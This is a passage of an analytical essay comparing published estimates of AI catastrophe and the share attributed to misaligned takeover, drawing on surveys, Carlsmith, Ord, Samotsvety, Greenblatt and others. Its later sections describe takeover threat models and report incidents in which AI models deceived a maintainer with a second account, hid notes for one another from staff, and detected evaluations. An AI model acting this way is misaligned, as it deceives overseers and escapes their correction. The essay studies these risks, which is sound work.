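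The first question also leaves out most misuse, though less clearly. Bensinger told respondents to compare the actual future with one in which civilisation made an enormous effort on technical safety, such as ten thousand top researchers working for 200 years. Misuse would count only if such research could have prevented it. A few respondents did include some misuse. One, who answered 10% to the first question and 5% to the second, reasoned that so much research might also fix coordination failures, including nuclear war and authoritarianism. Another gave a slightly higher figure for the first question because some AI problems besides alignment have technical solutions.

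Most respondents who commented on a gap between their answers gave the opposite reason. They thought that even if researchers solved the technical problem, the people building the most powerful systems might not apply the solution. One person answered 20% and 90% for roughly this reason, saying that enough technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. The difference between the two medians is therefore unrelated to misuse.

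The wording of the questions made a big difference to some respondents' answers. One answered 50% to the second question but said this included futures in which nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI, and that on a narrower reading the answer would be about 15%. Another pointed out that the people deploying AI might have bad intentions, in which case the world could be better off if the systems ignored them. That respondent answered 56%, but would have answered 38% if taking the question literally.

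### When the part is larger than the whole

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked for the total risk from every source, while Bensinger's second question covered only AI systems that don't do what their operators want. Yet the answers to Bensinger's question were much higher. Comparing the two surveys makes one part of the risk larger than the total, which is impossible.

| | Total AI risk (August 2020) | Risk from unintended AI behaviour (May 2021) |
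|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 75 | 44 |
| Median | 10% | 30% |
| Mean | 23% | about 40% |

The mix of respondents is part of the explanation. Five of the 27 people who named their employer in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the earlier survey, and MIRI's respondents gave the second question a mean of 80%. MIRI staff made up about 15% of the people Bensinger invited and 19% of the respondents who gave an affiliation, so their share was large mostly because he invited many of them, not because they were especially keen to reply to a colleague.

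Without MIRI staff and those who named no employer, the mean drops to about 28%, with a median of 26%. That is still higher than the earlier total, so something else must have contributed. Bensinger invited staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which the earlier survey did not list among its organisations. Clarke and his co-authors asked respondents to choose from a list of probabilities, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal. Bensinger let respondents enter their own figures. Some of his respondents had also been following an online argument in which he defended high estimates. No one has tested these factors separately, so it is not known how much each one mattered.

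Bensinger's 2017 prediction about his own field was too high. He expected at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations to give a probability above 10% on a question close to the first one in his survey. Of the technical and strategy researchers from those organisations who answered in 2021, 11 of 19 (58%) did.

### What samples of safety researchers can show

Most people who work on AI safety chose the job because they think AI is dangerous, so their estimates of total risk are a poor guide to what experts in general believe. Alexander reports that individual estimates in the 2020 survey ranged from 0.1% to 100%, so not everyone in the field was pessimistic, but people who saw no danger at all would rarely have been on the survey's mailing list.

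The effect of this selection on the shares is less obvious. In 2020 most of the field's discussion of existential risk was about misaligned systems taking control, and those arguments had persuaded many people to join. Someone who mainly feared engineered pandemics would more likely have gone into biosecurity, and someone worried about dictators into politics or human rights. This should have raised the share for misaligned takeover, yet surprisingly, that scenario got only about half. However, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario after entering the field. Clarke and colleagues caution that some may have done so because they came to expect other catastrophes to happen first.

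A respondent's job within the field also seems to matter. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that people in policy gave somewhat more weight to war and misuse, while technical researchers gave somewhat more to alignment failures. Alexander found the graphs hard to read but put the difference at something like 15% versus 10%. If that applied to war and misuse separately, policy specialists would give the two a combined 30% and technical researchers would give them 20%, and neither group is obviously the better one to ask.

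The survey's median of 10% covers every existential catastrophe due to AI, including wars, misuse and outcomes that people survive. Alexander misread it as the chance that unaligned AI causes human extinction. Respondents put about half of the probability on misaligned systems, so 5% would be a better rough figure for catastrophe from that source, and the figure for extinction would be lower still. A precise number would require multiplying each respondent's total by the share that person gave to misaligned systems, which matters if the most worried people also put the most weight on takeover. The researchers who ran the survey have the data for this but published only abbreviated results.

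### Has anyone asked again?

The scenario question appears not to have been repeated. As of May 2023, AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) listed only two surveys of safety and governance experts, both described here. A February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in the field asked for an estimate of total risk and for views on where resources should go, but not for a breakdown of the risk.

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is the closest thing to an update, but it can't replace the old question. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, in groups of 34 to 163 people, so often no single person's estimates can be turned into shares. Saeri and colleagues also warn of selection effects, because experts may be particularly worried about their own specialties and people who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be more worried to begin with.

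The shares from August 2020 are therefore still the only ones of their kind from a sizeable group of safety researchers. The respondents gave them more than two years before ChatGPT came out, and more than four years before Kulveit and colleagues argued that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. The shares are useful evidence that the field was already divided over what would go wrong, but they are badly out of date as a guide to what safety researchers think now.

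## Estimates of misalignment risk that are read as total AI risk

Some of the best-known probabilities of AI catastrophe cover only misaligned AI. The questions in Bensinger's survey, for example, left out nearly all misuse. Joseph Carlsmith's 5% and Toby Ord's 1 in 10 are more widely cited examples. Carlsmith spelled out what his number covered, while Ord labelled his as the risk from "unaligned" AI without defining the term exactly. People who repeat these numbers can easily drop such limits, and the risk from misalignment is then mistaken for the total. People also make the reverse mistake, repeating a figure for everything that could go wrong as the chance that AI kills everyone.

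### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He set out to test one argument for expecting an existential catastrophe by 2070. It concerns what he calls APS systems, which have three properties:

- advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion;
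- agentic planning: they make and carry out plans to reach objectives;
- strategic awareness: they have a reasonably accurate picture of what they could do with power over people.

Power helps with almost any objective, so a system of this kind with slightly wrong objectives would have a reason to gain power and to resist anyone trying to take it away.

Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The last column gives the running product of these probabilities.

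| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
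| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth premises lower the result most. On the third, Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets. He thought ordinary testing would catch many problems before release, though a system could pass the tests by pretending to be safer than it was, and he did not know how common that would be. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control, and that people would have strong reasons to fight back. He still put the probability of this premise as high as 40%, because a world that had allowed that much damage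 would already be in serious trouble.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He did not publish new figures for the six premises, so the product of the probabilities in the table no longer matches his overall estimate. Raising each of the first five probabilities by only 6 to 11 percentage points roughly doubles the product, to 10%. AI systems have become far more autonomous since 2021, which makes the first two premises look more likely. Setting both to 95% and leaving the rest unchanged gives about 9%.

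Carlsmith did not claim much precision. When he used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### What the 5% leaves out

Carlsmith says on the first page of the introduction that his argument is only one version of the worry about AI. His estimate does not include:

- catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people, which takes out most misuse and power concentration;
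- misaligned AI that ruins humanity's future without seeking power;
- a gradual loss of influence to AI systems that do as they are told, since the fourth premise requires systems that seek power in ways nobody intended;
- anything that happens after 2070.

Carlsmith's published figure also leaves out a few misalignment catastrophes. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so, which would make the second premise false. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He adds nothing for the items in the list, so his estimate of total AI risk must be at least as high as his published figure, but the report doesn't give enough information to tell how much higher.

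A summary of Carlsmith's estimate that doesn't mention misalignment is accurate only if it presents the figure as a minimum. Nate Soares of MIRI, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreed that there was "at least a 5% chance of catastrophic risk from AI by 2070". This mentions neither misalignment nor power-seeking, but it follows from Carlsmith's estimate because total risk can't be smaller than the risk from one source. An AI-generated abstract on an online bibliography's page for Lifland's *Review of Joseph Carlsmith, 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'* (2022) gives the estimate as a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. Because it omits "at least", it presents the risk from one source as the total. Lifland's own abstract avoids this problem by referring to "misaligned, power-seeking" AI.

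Journalists also present estimates of misalignment risk as total AI risk. The headline of Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* uses the top of Paul Christiano's range for an AI takeover that kills many or most people, but in the same interview Christiano put the overall chance of doom at up to about 50%.

Mistaking a misalignment estimate for total AI risk matters more when the estimate is low. Soares thought Carlsmith's 5% was much too low, partly because splitting an argument into many steps tends to push the product of their probabilities down. Carlsmith had included a shorter version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. Soares put the same three at 85%, 95% and 95%, which comes to 77%. All other sources of risk could add at most 23 points to that figure, so reading it as his total would not be far wrong.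 But someone who puts misaligned takeover at 5% might put total risk at 6% or at 30%, so misaligned takeover could make up 83% of the total or only 17%.

### Ord's 1 in 10

In a table of existential risks in *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave "unaligned artificial intelligence" a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He assumed about a 1 in 2 chance that AI agents able to outperform humans at almost every task would be developed in that time, so his estimate implies about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if they are developed.

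No other row of the table mentions AI, so it is natural to read 1 in 10 as Ord's figure for AI risk in general. Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, noticed that Ord never says in the book exactly what "unaligned" covers. Ord writes mostly about an AI system seizing control, but he also names "other threats", including a slow slide into a future run by AI and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems. Aird could not tell whether the 1 in 10 included these threats, whether Ord thought them negligible, or whether he took them seriously but did not estimate them.

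At least some risks from AI misuse and power concentration seem to belong in other rows of Ord's table. He gives engineered pandemics 1 in 30. In the pandemics section of his February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, before he gets to AI risk, he discusses chatbots that could help terrorists make pathogens. A plague that terrorists designed with AI would therefore count as a pandemic. A permanent dictatorship that depended on AI would probably fall under "other anthropogenic risks", which he puts at 1 in 50 and which, as Aird notes, include dystopias.

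Ord puts existential risk this century at 10% from unaligned AI and 1 in 6, or about 17%, from all causes. His total AI risk must therefore be between 10% and 17%, with unaligned AI making up at least 60% of it. A reader who takes the 10% as the total would understate it by at most about 7 percentage points. These limits apply only to his central estimates, each of which he warns could easily be three times too high or too low.

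Ord has apparently not changed the figure. In the 2024 talk he said that he had rounded his numbers, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had "moved that far". He thought some changes had lowered the risk from AI and others had raised it. Language models are not agents by nature, so the takeover scenario he had focused on in the book does not directly apply to them, and they have read a vast amount about human values. Governments had also begun to take the danger seriously. But some of the largest companies in the world were now racing to build AI, and he thought the race would lead them to take more risks.

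Ord's most recent long interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), was recorded in July 2026 and gives a median date of 2038 for AI capable of taking over the world. The published summary has no new probability of catastrophe. It mentions a 1% chance of extinction only to show that even so small a risk would mean about 80 million expected deaths. Someone could easily quote the 1% as a new and much lower estimate.

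### The Samotsvety forecasts

A newsletter made a different mistake when it tried to work out a share from two published forecasts by Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong track records. Eleven members answered questions about AI risk, and Eli Lifland, one of the group's founders, combined their answers.

| Question | Combined forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 3% to 91.5% |
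| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 45% to 99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI is developed by 2070 | 38% | 4% to 98% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 45% to 80% |

Transformative AI and AGI (artificial general intelligence) both roughly mean AI that changes the economy as much as cheap machine substitutes for all human workers would. For the first two questions, forecasters were told to assume that no other catastrophe came first. According to a footnote, the 38% covers any existential catastrophe that AI causes, including those without a misaligned takeover.

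*Future Matters*, a newsletter about the long-term future, set the 25% beside the 38% and concluded that takeover was about two thirds of the risk. Lifland wrote in to say that this was wrong. The 38% assumes that AGI arrives, while the 25% also counts the futures in which no very powerful AI is ever built and a takeover is impossible. To compare the two, he first worked out the chance of takeover if transformative AI does arrive:

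0.25 ÷ 0.81 = 0.31

0.31 ÷ 0.38 = 82%

Without intermediate rounding, the answer is 81%. The newsletter apologised and now gives the figure as "roughly four fifths". The correction also gives an approximate total for AI risk. If the 38% held for transformative AI arriving at any time this century, the total would be 0.81 × 0.38, or about 31%. Quoting Samotsvety's 25% as its figure for all AI risk would then understate it by about 6 percentage points.

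The corrected share is only approximate, mainly because the dates differ. The 31% is an average over every year up to 2100 in which transformative AI might arrive, and it counts only takeovers before 2100. The 38% covers only AGI that arrives by 2070, and it has no deadline for the catastrophe. Suppose the forecasters gave transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2070 and a 21% chance of arriving between then and 2100. Suppose also that late arrivals lead to a takeover before 2100 only 15% of the time, because people have had longer to prepare and there are fewer years left to count. Early arrivals would then have to lead to a takeover about 36.4% of the time to produce the overall 25%. Takeover's share would be 36.4 ÷ 38, or about 96%. If late arrivals were more dangerous than early ones, the share would be below 81%, though that seems less likely.

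The definitions don't match perfectly either. Dividing by the 73% for AGI instead of the 81% for transformative AI raises the share to 90%. A few takeovers might turn out well enough not to be existential catastrophes, and excluding them would lower the share.

The share also depends on whose forecasts are included. Five of the eleven forecasters had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously, before they joined the group. Their combined answers to the first three questions were 14%, 86% and 23%. The same calculation gives them a share of 71% and a much lower level of risk. Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answer to each question before averaging, so the numbers he divided may come from different sets of people. The forecasts support the claim that most of the risk, as this group saw it in 2022, came from misaligned takeover, but they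 aren't precise enough to show whether the share was 70% or 90%.

### When a total is read as the chance that AI kills everyone

In September 2025 an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". He did not specify a cause or a timeframe, or say whether anyone would die.

News outlets specified outcomes that the estimate had left vague. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), from the outlet that had hosted the interview, explained p(doom) as the probability that AI "destroys humanity". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described the figure as the chance of a "society-ending disaster", and Windows Central described it as the chance of "AI dooming us all".

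A year later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cited Amodei's 25% in a story about human extinction. The article covered the alarm that followed when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the odds of extinction within a decade at over 10%. It said that influential people had held similar views for years, and listed Amodei's figure after Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% for extinction. It later explained that "doom" covers several paths, from people using AI as a weapon to systems escaping human control, but did not apply this distinction to the estimates.

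Amodei's answer doesn't show that he is more worried than Hubinger that AI will wipe out humanity, though anyone who reads down that list will think so. The dangers in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* include seizures of power, and a permanent dictatorship would surely count as things going really, really badly even if billions of people went on living. Amodei didn't divide up his 25%, but as an illustration with invented fractions, if misaligned AI made up half of it and humanity died out in half of those cases, his figure for extinction by misaligned AI would be about 6%. Scott Alexander made the same kind of mistake when he misread the median in the 2020 survey of safety researchers.

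### Questions to ask of a quoted figure

Before comparing two probabilities of AI catastrophe, a reader needs to know which causes and which outcomes each one covers, whether it has a deadline, and what it takes for granted. For the figures above, the answers are:

| Figure | Causes | Outcome | Deadline | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 5%, later over 10% | Misaligned AI that seeks power | Existential catastrophe | 2070 | None |
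| Ord, 1 in 10 | "Unaligned" AI, never exactly defined | Existential catastrophe | About 2120 | None |
| Samotsvety, 25% | Misaligned AI | Takeover | 2100 | No earlier catastrophe |
| Samotsvety, 38% | Any involving AI | Existential catastrophe | None | AGI by 2070 |
| Amodei, 25% | Not stated | Things go "really, really badly" | None | Not stated |
| Hubinger, over 10% | AI, by any route | Human extinction | About 2036 | None |

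People may also have changed their estimates since they gave them. Carlsmith, for example, replaced his 5% figure in 2022.

A forecaster's estimate for one source of risk, such as misalignment, is a minimum for their total AI risk, and their estimate of the total is a maximum for each source. An estimate that assumes AGI has to be multiplied by the chance of AGI before it can be compared with one that doesn't. Estimates with different deadlines are harder to compare, because converting a risk by 2070 into a risk by 2100 requires knowing when the forecaster expects the danger to come, and few forecasters have published that.

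## Individual estimates that put most of the risk on misaligned takeover

A few people have published both a probability of misaligned takeover and a total risk, which allows takeover's share to be calculated. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is the clearest example of someone who gives it a large share. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (Shlegeris and Greenblatt), he put misaligned takeover at 35%, and the chance that anything goes catastrophically wrong, takeover included, at "maybe 50%". Misaligned takeover is therefore 70% of his total (35 ÷ 50). His examples for the other 15 points were authoritarian takeovers and power grabs by people who do very bad things with the world.

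The estimate dates from about the middle of 2025. Greenblatt started at Redwood around December 2021, and he and his colleague Buck Shlegeris agreed in the recording that this was three and a half years earlier. Shlegeris took five months to edit it, so the podcast came out around the end of the year.

Greenblatt's figure for takeover has hardly changed since. In August 2026, he debated the subject with Dwarkesh Patel on Patel's podcast and gave a 35% to 40% chance of a takeover by 2040 (Patel and Greenblatt, 2026, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*). He didn't give a new total, but if other sources still add 15 points, takeover now makes up 70% to 73% of the risk.

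### Which power grabs count

The 15 points cover only cases where a small group seizes power, keeps it, and uses it in ways Greenblatt considers unreasonable. A coup like that of the fictional Dr Reeves would count only if his rule lasted and he used his power badly. Greenblatt did not say how likely he thinks human power grabs are overall.

He made the same exception for AI, leaving out takeovers after which the AI turned out to be fairly reasonable. This makes the 70% slightly uncertain. He confirmed that the 50% included his entire 35% probability of misaligned takeover, but the 50% is supposed to exclude takeovers that end well. If a tenth of takeovers end well and the total stays at 50%, only 31.5 of the 35 points belong in it, and the share is 63%.

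### A likely takeover that isn't the main uncertainty

In a 2026 exchange with a reader, Shlegeris gave takeover a similar probability, about 35% within ten years, and called it the main reason he expects mass deaths in that time. He also mostly agreed with Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, on average, and lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 9% chance of extinction through takeover.

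Yet on the podcast Shlegeris said that takeover was not by far the largest part of his uncertainty about how good the future will be. He and Greenblatt each ranked the sources of that uncertainty, without much confidence in the order:

| Place | Greenblatt | Shlegeris |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How the people in control decide what to do with the future | The same |
| 2 | Misaligned takeover | Misaligned takeover, perhaps tied for first |
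| 3 | Who is in control | Failures of acausal trade |
| 4 | Other problems, including acausal trade | Which humans are in control |

Acausal trade is a hypothetical form of cooperation between civilisations that can't communicate but can predict each other's choices. Shlegeris didn't name takeover when he read out his list, but he left only second place blank.

There is no contradiction here, because a source can be a large part of the risk of catastrophe and a small part of the uncertainty about the future. Greenblatt uses a scale that runs from a universe given over to some arbitrary goal of an AI, at 0, to the best future anyone could achieve, at 100. If humans stay in control and most of the world is about as democratic as France, he expects a score of only 10 to 20, mainly because people won't think very hard about what to do with such enormous resources. Most of the scale therefore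 lies between an ordinary human future and an excellent one. The figures below are invented to show the effect:

| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 35% | 0 |
| Human control, resources mostly wasted | 52% | 10 |
| Human control, resources used well | 13% | 80 |

The mean value is 15.6, and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is about 641. Learning whether a takeover will happen would remove about 131 of that variance on average, or a fifth. The rest depends on what humans do if they keep control. But takeover is the only future in the table with a value of zero, so someone who counts only zero-value futures as catastrophes would attribute all of the risk to takeover.

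A future worth 10 points out of 100 has arguably lost most of humanity's potential, so a stricter standard would count it as an existential catastrophe. The total would then rise to 87%, and takeover's share would fall to 40%. Greenblatt's 70% could change in the same way, since his 50% total doesn't include democratic futures that waste most of what was possible.

Greenblatt gave an example to show that the probability of takeover can be misleading by itself. A world with a 5% chance of takeover that otherwise achieves 10% of the possible value has an expected value of 9.5%. A world with an 80% chance of takeover that otherwise achieves 50% has a slightly higher expected value, 10%. He wasn't recommending that anyone accept more takeover risk in exchange for a better outcome otherwise. He and Shlegeris put most of their effort into preventing takeover because they think it is easier to influence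 than the other items on their lists.

### When takeover is nearly all of the risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give takeover an even larger share. This is partly arithmetic, because total risk can't exceed 100%. Soares puts the risk of misaligned takeover at 77%, so it must make up at least 77% of his total, whatever risk he assigns to dictators and terrorists.

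Greenblatt had heard from others that Yudkowsky and Soares expect most of the achievable value to be achieved if humanity avoids takeover, though he warned that he might have this wrong. Shlegeris believed something similar around 2010, but changed his mind after thinking about what different countries are likely to want when AI becomes very powerful. He expects many of them to get a good part of what they want unless a war removes some of them, and he doesn't much like what they want.

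These estimates also depend on how fast AI improves. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay with a similar outlook, starts from the claim that AI capable of real scientific work will vastly outperform humans as soon as it exists or very soon afterwards. If that's right, there will be little time in which AI is strong enough to make someone a dictator but weak enough for that person to control. People who expect slower progress have to give more weight to coups and misuse.

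### Estimates with less certainty

Large shares for takeover don't require a near-certain disaster. Christiano (2023), in *My views on “doom”*, published a set of personal estimates, and a reader replied with a sketch that put takeover at 24%. The reader started with a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from misuse. In the remaining 90%, AI takes over before anyone solves alignment 40% of the time. Finally, the reader set aside a third of all probability for futures that fit none of these categories, leaving about 0.67 to multiply by:

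Takeover: 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.67 = 24%

Misuse: 0.10 × 0.67 = 7%

The two add up to 31%, and takeover accounts for about 78% of that. The weak point is that this leaves out the unclassified third of futures. If half of those were catastrophes of some other kind, the total would be about 47% and takeover's share would drop to about half.

Estimates are harder to place for Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI progress speeds up sharply. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) defines a point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems to pass this point will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses much of its potential in another way. The total risk is 44% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30), assuming that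 AI passes the point of no return.

The 20% alone makes up 45% of Alexander's total. The other 24 points include partly misaligned AI as well as regimes with abhorrent values, engineered plagues and nuclear war. Alexander doesn't say how many of those points come from partly misaligned AI, but it is probably more than 2, which would make misalignment more than half of his total.

His co-authors have been less specific about how they would divide the risk. AI 2027 has two endings, and the team thought the one with a misaligned takeover was more likely. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the authors differ on the exact probabilities. They also tried to write a good ending in which alignment takes longer than a few months to solve, but could not make the international politics believable, which helps explain why they worry about takeover.

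Evan Hubinger's estimate of an over 10% chance of human extinction within a decade has no breakdown either. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports his view that nobody has a clear way to align a future superintelligence. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) reports that he thinks the risk from current models is low but worries that AI may soon start improving itself. Both concerns suggest that he is thinking mostly of misalignment, but they don't justify attributing the whole figure to it.

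### Misaligned AI resists correction

A capable misaligned AI, unlike most faulty machines, might stop engineers from fixing it. This is the main reason to expect a takeover to be both hard to prevent and permanent. In the scenario Greenblatt described to Patel, AI companies penalise the cheating they catch but accidentally reward the cheating they miss. Over many rounds of training, AI systems learn to cheat where people can't see it. Later, these systems do most of the companies' research, including training their own successors, and can pass their goals on to them. The same thing happens in the takeover ending of AI 2027.

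Two incidents from 2026 came up in the debate. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project. When the maintainer rejected it, the model created another account to argue that the code was harmless. At OpenAI, internal models hid notes for one another in a software package manager to help with evaluations, and staff took more than a month to find out. These cases make the takeover story more believable, since the models deceived people and cooperated with each other though no one had deliberately trained them to. But in both cases the models seem to have been trying to succeed at a task rather than gain lasting power, and people caught them.

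Patel saw no reason why punishing an AI should always teach it to hide bad behaviour better. He argued that children sometimes learn to conceal what they do, but most also learn not to steal, and that companies can test an AI in far more situations than any parent could arrange. He added that newer models had done better in Anthropic's alignment audits even as the company used much more of the kind of training that Greenblatt blames. Greenblatt accepted the audits as some evidence of improvement, but he thought that the models often detected that they were being tested, and that bad behaviour was becoming rarer while the worst cases became more serious.

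Patel also expected smaller disasters to come first. He suggested that if an AI killed a thousand people to raise a company's quarterly profits, the public would demand a real solution before anyone went further. Greenblatt thought that was possible, but he could also imagine the United States and China each deciding that they had to keep going, or companies applying a fix that stopped the visible incidents without removing their cause. Alexander puts the chance of a scare on the scale of 9/11 before the point of no return at only 50%.

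Alexander is hopeful for a different reason. A misaligned AI doing alignment research can't simply do it badly, because it needs to align its successor with its own goals. It has to do good research in secret while showing humans convincing fake results, and humans with lie detectors or rival AI systems might notice.

Patel finished the debate more worried about destructive cheating but still not convinced that a takeover was very likely, which seems a fair reading of the evidence. Resistance to correction is a strong reason to think a successful takeover would be permanent, but a weaker reason to think one will begin. The share of risk assigned to misaligned takeover depends on both how likely one is to begin and how likely it is to be permanent.

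### Survivors can recover from misuse and war

Terrorists who release a virus, or governments that fight a nuclear war, may kill billions of people, but afterwards nobody is necessarily trying to kill the survivors, so they can rebuild. A misaligned AI in control of the world could prevent survivors from rebuilding.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) separates humans weaponising AI from humans losing control of it, and includes biological weapons under both. In AI 2027, the AI systems kill almost everyone with a bioweapon, but only after building enough robots to manage without people. A small group of terrorists would have no robots to send after the survivors.

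Misuse can therefore be the more likely disaster and still account for the smaller share of existential risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mass-casualty misuse has a 30% chance of happening and that humanity would fail to recover from it one time in ten. Suppose also that takeover has a 10% chance of happening and would be permanent nine times in ten. Misuse then contributes 3 percentage points of existential risk, and takeover contributes 9, which is three quarters of their combined total.

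The result depends heavily on the one-in-ten figure, for which nobody has good evidence. Alexander's list of permanent losses includes a bioweapon that kills everyone, although he expects an early scare to bring tighter controls. Humanity could also survive a war without recovering from it. One side could gain permanent control over everyone else, or the survivors could be left with worse institutions just as they had to decide what to do about AI. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to lower misuse's share of extinction risk than its share of existential risk as a whole.

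### Human rulers keep some human values

Even a dictator usually cares about some of the things other people care about, whereas a misaligned AI might care about none of them. Alexander thinks most successful coups would probably turn out all right. A ruler with unlimited wealth and a completely secure position would have no reason to be brutal except sadism, and most people aren't that sadistic. If humanity spread to other stars, the ruler would have little control over people so far away.

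Greenblatt's total excludes some outcomes on a similar judgement, and these exclusions considerably affect misaligned takeover's share. If all 15 of his remaining points come from human power grabs, and he thinks half of such power grabs turn out acceptably, he would be giving power grabs overall a 30% chance, almost as much as misaligned takeover. On those assumptions, someone who counted every permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe would add the 15 excluded points, making the total 65% and misaligned takeover's share 54%.

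There are good reasons to doubt that rulers would be so harmless. Someone willing to take over a country by force is likely to be more ruthless than most people. A ruler with AI would not need the support of soldiers and officials, and *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this could lead to states more stable and more totalitarian than any in history. Even a ruler with ordinary human values could do terrible things without wanting to be cruel. Shlegeris, for example, worries that people would choose to keep factory farming.

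A misaligned AI might also keep some human values. Greenblatt guesses that humanity would survive three out of four AI takeovers, and he allows that the AI might behave fairly well in some of them. He also points out that a future with suffering on a huge scale could be worse than one devoted to an AI's arbitrary goal. A cruel human ruler could therefore, in principle, be worse than an indifferent AI. Human takeover and AI takeover probably do differ in the odds of a tolerable outcome, but nobody has measured the difference.

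### It takes a capable adversary to derail the world

The reader who put takeover at 24% thought the world was very robust and it would take "active effort to really derail it". Companies, governments and ordinary people respond when things go wrong. Unlike accidents and bad policies, an intelligent opponent adapts to those responses, and a misaligned AI could be the most capable opponent humanity has ever had.

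This argument works better against accidents than against coups, because the opponent could be human. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks takeover by power-seeking AI as the most pressing problem, but warns that some of the same dynamics could let the people who control AI seize power. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an essay that argues against AI doom, thought the danger depends on how capable a rogue agent is compared with everyone else, whether that agent is a person or a machine. On this view, the worry is that one party gets far ahead, and a single AI among many equally capable ones would not get very far.

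Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, told 80,000 Hours that a handful of companies might each run millions of copies of their best few systems, so that about ten minds would decide almost everything. In his view, nobody, including a would-be dictator, could choose the values of those minds, because nobody has solved alignment. If he is right, human power grabs become a serious danger only once alignment works well enough for the people attempting them to rely on their AI systems.

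It is less clear whether many AI systems would act as one opponent. Patel could not see why systems trained to work for separate companies would join a common uprising. Greenblatt replied that models inherit traits from their predecessors in ways that developers find hard to remove. At Google DeepMind, he said, models kept saying they were failures. Staff traced this to data used in an early stage of training, and the behavior persisted after they had removed every example that looked depressed. This example only shows a trait passing down one company's line of models. Rival companies' systems would need some other link to cooperate, such as the shared memory that Greenblatt thinks companies might one day trade.

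Gradual disempowerment needs no adversary. The reader with the 24% figure seems to have recognized this, and described the world as robust against extinction but not against takeover or "other failures" that nothing outside would correct. Those failures could easily include a slow loss of human influence, but the reader's sketch has no separate number for it.

### Do people give the highest estimates to what they study?

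A simpler explanation may be that Greenblatt, Shlegeris, Yudkowsky, Soares and Hubinger all work on misaligned AI. People who spend every day on one danger can think of many ways for it to happen, and they group the dangers they think about less into a remainder. Greenblatt, for example, gave a number for takeover and then a round total that leaves 15 percentage points for everything else. Shlegeris also described a kind of purity test among people who worry about the long-term future, in which takeover is the serious concern and the abuse of AI by bad people is a soft option. Such pressure could easily push up estimates of takeover risk.

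The usual reply is that the belief comes before the work, since people who think takeover is the likeliest catastrophe have a good reason to work on it. The same applies to the safety researchers who answer surveys. Both explanations predict the same pattern, so the pattern isn't evidence for one over the other. Full breakdowns of AI risk from people who study coups or biological weapons would help, but the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues doesn't provide them.

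Some evidence counts against the simple version of the charge. Greenblatt and Shlegeris both ranked how humans will use their power as a larger source of uncertainty than takeover, although their own organisation works mostly on takeover. Christiano, who has spent much of his career on alignment, puts slightly less than half of his total on takeover.

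## Individual estimates that put half or more of the risk elsewhere

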